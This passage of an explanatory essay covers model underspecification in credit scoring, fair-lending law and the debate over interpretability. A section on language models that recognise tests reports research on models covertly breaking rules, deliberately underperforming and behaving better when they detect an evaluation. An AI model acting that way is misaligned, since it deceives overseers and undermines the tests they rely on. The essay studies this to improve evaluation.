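| Income | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| Time at address | 10 | 20 | 25 |

Comparing the applicant with all applicants gives income as the main reason, with a gap of 25 points, while comparing them with those who just passed gives time at address, with a gap of 15. Both methods are acceptable and both answers describe the model accurately, so the stated reason depends on the comparison even when the model is fixed.

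Good models can make the same decision for different reasons. Marx and colleagues found two models of new arrests that had the same error, 32.7% in training and 33.4% in testing, and made the same prediction for everyone in the test set. Yet one model gave 0.5 points for being 25 or younger, and the other gave 10.3. If lenders used two such scorecards, a young applicant could be refused under both, even though age had a negligible effect on one score and a major effect on the other.

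A stated reason can therefore be accurate when the lender sends it and still be poor advice. An applicant whose notice gives "time at address" as the reason might wait two years before reapplying, but by then the lender might have retrained its model and be scoring time in the same job instead. To give useful advice, the lender would also have to check whether the reason holds across its other models that perform well.

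American lenders still have a duty to give reasons, but the CFPB has withdrawn its guidance on applying that duty to AI. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that using a complex algorithm does not excuse them from giving specific reasons. CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that ticking a reason on the standard form is enough only if it is specific and is a principal reason. The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). Regulation B still requires specific reasons. A 2026 rule changed other parts of the regulation but not the notices, as the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, explains in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*.

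The European Union's AI Act goes further. It classes credit scoring and many medical devices as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must make them accurate and robust enough for their purpose and transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. But an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties on high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

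### The search for a less discriminatory model

If many models are equally accurate, a firm may be able to choose one that treats groups more equally. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that the law should require firms to look for such a model.

For example, suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 50 in each group would repay. One model approves all 50 men who would repay and 20 who would not, but only 30 women, all of whom would repay. It makes 40 errors, so it is 80% accurate, and it approves 70% of men and 30% of women. Another model approves 50 applicants in each group, 40 who would repay and 10 who would not. It is also 80% accurate, but it approves 50% of each group.

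More accurate models leave less room to reduce disparities by choosing a different model with the same accuracy. Each error changes the difference between the groups' approval rates by at most one point, so a model with four errors in this population could approve men and women at rates no more than four points apart. If the groups differed in how often they repay, no equally accurate model could remove most of that difference. Black and colleagues accept that large reductions are not guaranteed, but they note that models in lending, housing and employment often have both high error and large disparities.

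Black and colleagues base their legal argument on disparate impact, the doctrine that a seemingly neutral practice can be unlawful because of its effects. A plaintiff first shows that the practice disadvantages a protected group. The firm can then show that the practice serves a legitimate business need, but the plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that meets the need with less harm. Black and colleagues want the firm to show, at the second step, that it made a reasonable search for such alternatives. Plaintiffs rarely have the data or training pipeline needed to find one, whereas developers already compare many candidate models and could record each one's disparity along with its accuracy.

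Black and colleagues support this with the case of Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to decide on loans. Upstart agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants significantly less often than white applicants, then tried different subsets of the input features and different training settings. They report that this limited search found models with less disparity and comparable performance.

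Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) argue in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that no purely quantitative definition of such a model will work, so courts would have to rely on a standard of reasonableness. They also identify mathematical and computational limits on how efficiently a firm can search for one, but describe these limits as weak. Because the search compares models on held-out data, a firm should also run the same stress tests on the chosen model as on the one it replaces.

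In federal credit law, the argument has lost much of its basis for now. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule, effective 21 July 2026, that removed disparate impact from Regulation B and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise it. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* presents this as bringing the regulation into line with the statute. The National Consumer Law Center replies that regulators and courts had read the statute as covering disparate impact for 50 years. A lender can still be liable for intentionally using a neutral-looking factor as a proxy to disadvantage a group, but an unintended disparity is no longer enough for liability under the regulation.

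Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others filed the first in May 2026. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*. Written arguments run until 12 January 2027. In November the CFPB told the court in this case that the challenge is largely a policy disagreement, according to Perera (2026), in *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law*. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second lawsuit on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Disparate-impact claims remain possible for mortgages under the Fair Housing Act and for other loans under some state laws, so many lenders still have a legal reason to search.

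### Language models that may recognise a test

Tests of medical and credit models assume that the model does not behave differently because it is being tested. Developers of the most capable language models cannot assume this, because their models sometimes write, in the reasoning they produce before an answer, that a situation looks like a test. Good behaviour in a test could then come from a disposition that training produced, or from recognising the test. Recognition is an unrecorded factor, since it can affect behaviour and is usually much more common in tests than in use.

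Suppose a model secretly breaks its instructions in 0.4% of test cases. Two explanations fit this result equally well. The model might break its instructions at that rate everywhere, or it might recognise 90% of the tests and behave perfectly in those, but break its instructions in 4% of the rest. In the second case, if it mistook only 10% of real situations for tests, it would break its instructions in 0.9 × 4% = 3.6% of real situations, nine times the measured rate.

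In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, tried to reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. They used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written principles before it acts, with principles that forbade covert actions. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, the training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%.

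The researchers then examined the models' written reasoning, which often included remarks that the situation might be an evaluation. When they manipulated this awareness, covert actions became less common if the reasoning described the situation as a test and more common if it did not. They concluded that awareness of testing might explain part of the fall from 13% to 0.4%.

This is better evidence than a correlation between awareness and good behaviour, but the size of the effect in real use remains uncertain. A model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and editing its reasoning may change more than its awareness of the test. The result also does not show that the training failed. Even the 4% in the invented example would be well below the original model's 13%, although that 13% may be too low if the original model recognised some of the tests.

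Developers have since reported on the problem in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with recognising a test and found that some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common. The results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, were less conclusive. According to its system card, Apollo Research saw no egregious misalignment in early testing, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Apollo's caution is reasonable, since the test cannot distinguish the two explanations, but it leaves the developer with less evidence at release.

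More realistic tests would help if they were hard for the model to distinguish from real use. Developers can build such tests from records of real use and confine the model's actions to a simulation. This is easier for ordinary office tasks than for opportunities to do serious harm, which the records seldom contain.

### Whether good behaviour is enough

Some researchers think that testing and monitoring can justify deployment even if nobody understands the model. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that medicine already works this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and were justified because they could observe its effects. Plausible theories about how treatments work have often led doctors to use ones that did not help. On this view, a hospital should ask for a well-designed trial of the sepsis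 alarm rather than an account of its decision trees.

The comparison with drugs holds best for a fixed model. A trial can randomise patients, so it measures the alarm's effect on them regardless of which features the model uses. The comparison is weaker when the manufacturer retrains the model, because the new version is like a new drug with the same name. It fails for a model that behaves differently when it detects a test, since a drug such as aspirin does not do this.

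Rudin takes the opposite position in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). An explanation produced after training cannot match a complicated model everywhere, because it would then be the same model. It will therefore be wrong about some cases, and the user will not know which. She argues that people should use models simple enough to read, and that for tabular data with meaningful features this often reduces accuracy little or not at all. She suggests that for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs as well.

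The asthma rule in the pneumonia data supports Rudin's case for readable models, since people found and corrected it by reading the model. But readable models can still be underspecified. Marx and colleagues compared only linear scorecards, the kind Rudin recommends, and the choice among them still affected 44% of defendants. Reading a scorecard shows what that model uses, but it doesn't show whether a different model would have been equally good or whether a listed factor stands in for something nobody recorded.

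No one can yet build a language model that is both highly capable and simple enough to interpret directly. Evidence about how these models work has to come from experiments on circuits, probes and internal features, which have the limits described earlier. A developer could reasonably delay a release because of a worrying result from these experiments without taking a reassuring result as grounds to go ahead.

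The two sides disagree most about rare and irreversible failures. A lender can monitor defaults and correct its model, and a hospital can switch off a bad alarm, so behavioural evidence can accumulate without intolerable harm. But if one failure in 100,000 uses would be unacceptable, a developer needs about 300,000 independent tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is lower. Those tests would also have to resemble real use so closely that the model could not distinguish them from it. Where developers cannot run such tests, supporters of purely behavioural evidence have to accept the remaining risk or restrict what the model can do. Those who require evidence of mechanism have to wait for methods that can provide it.
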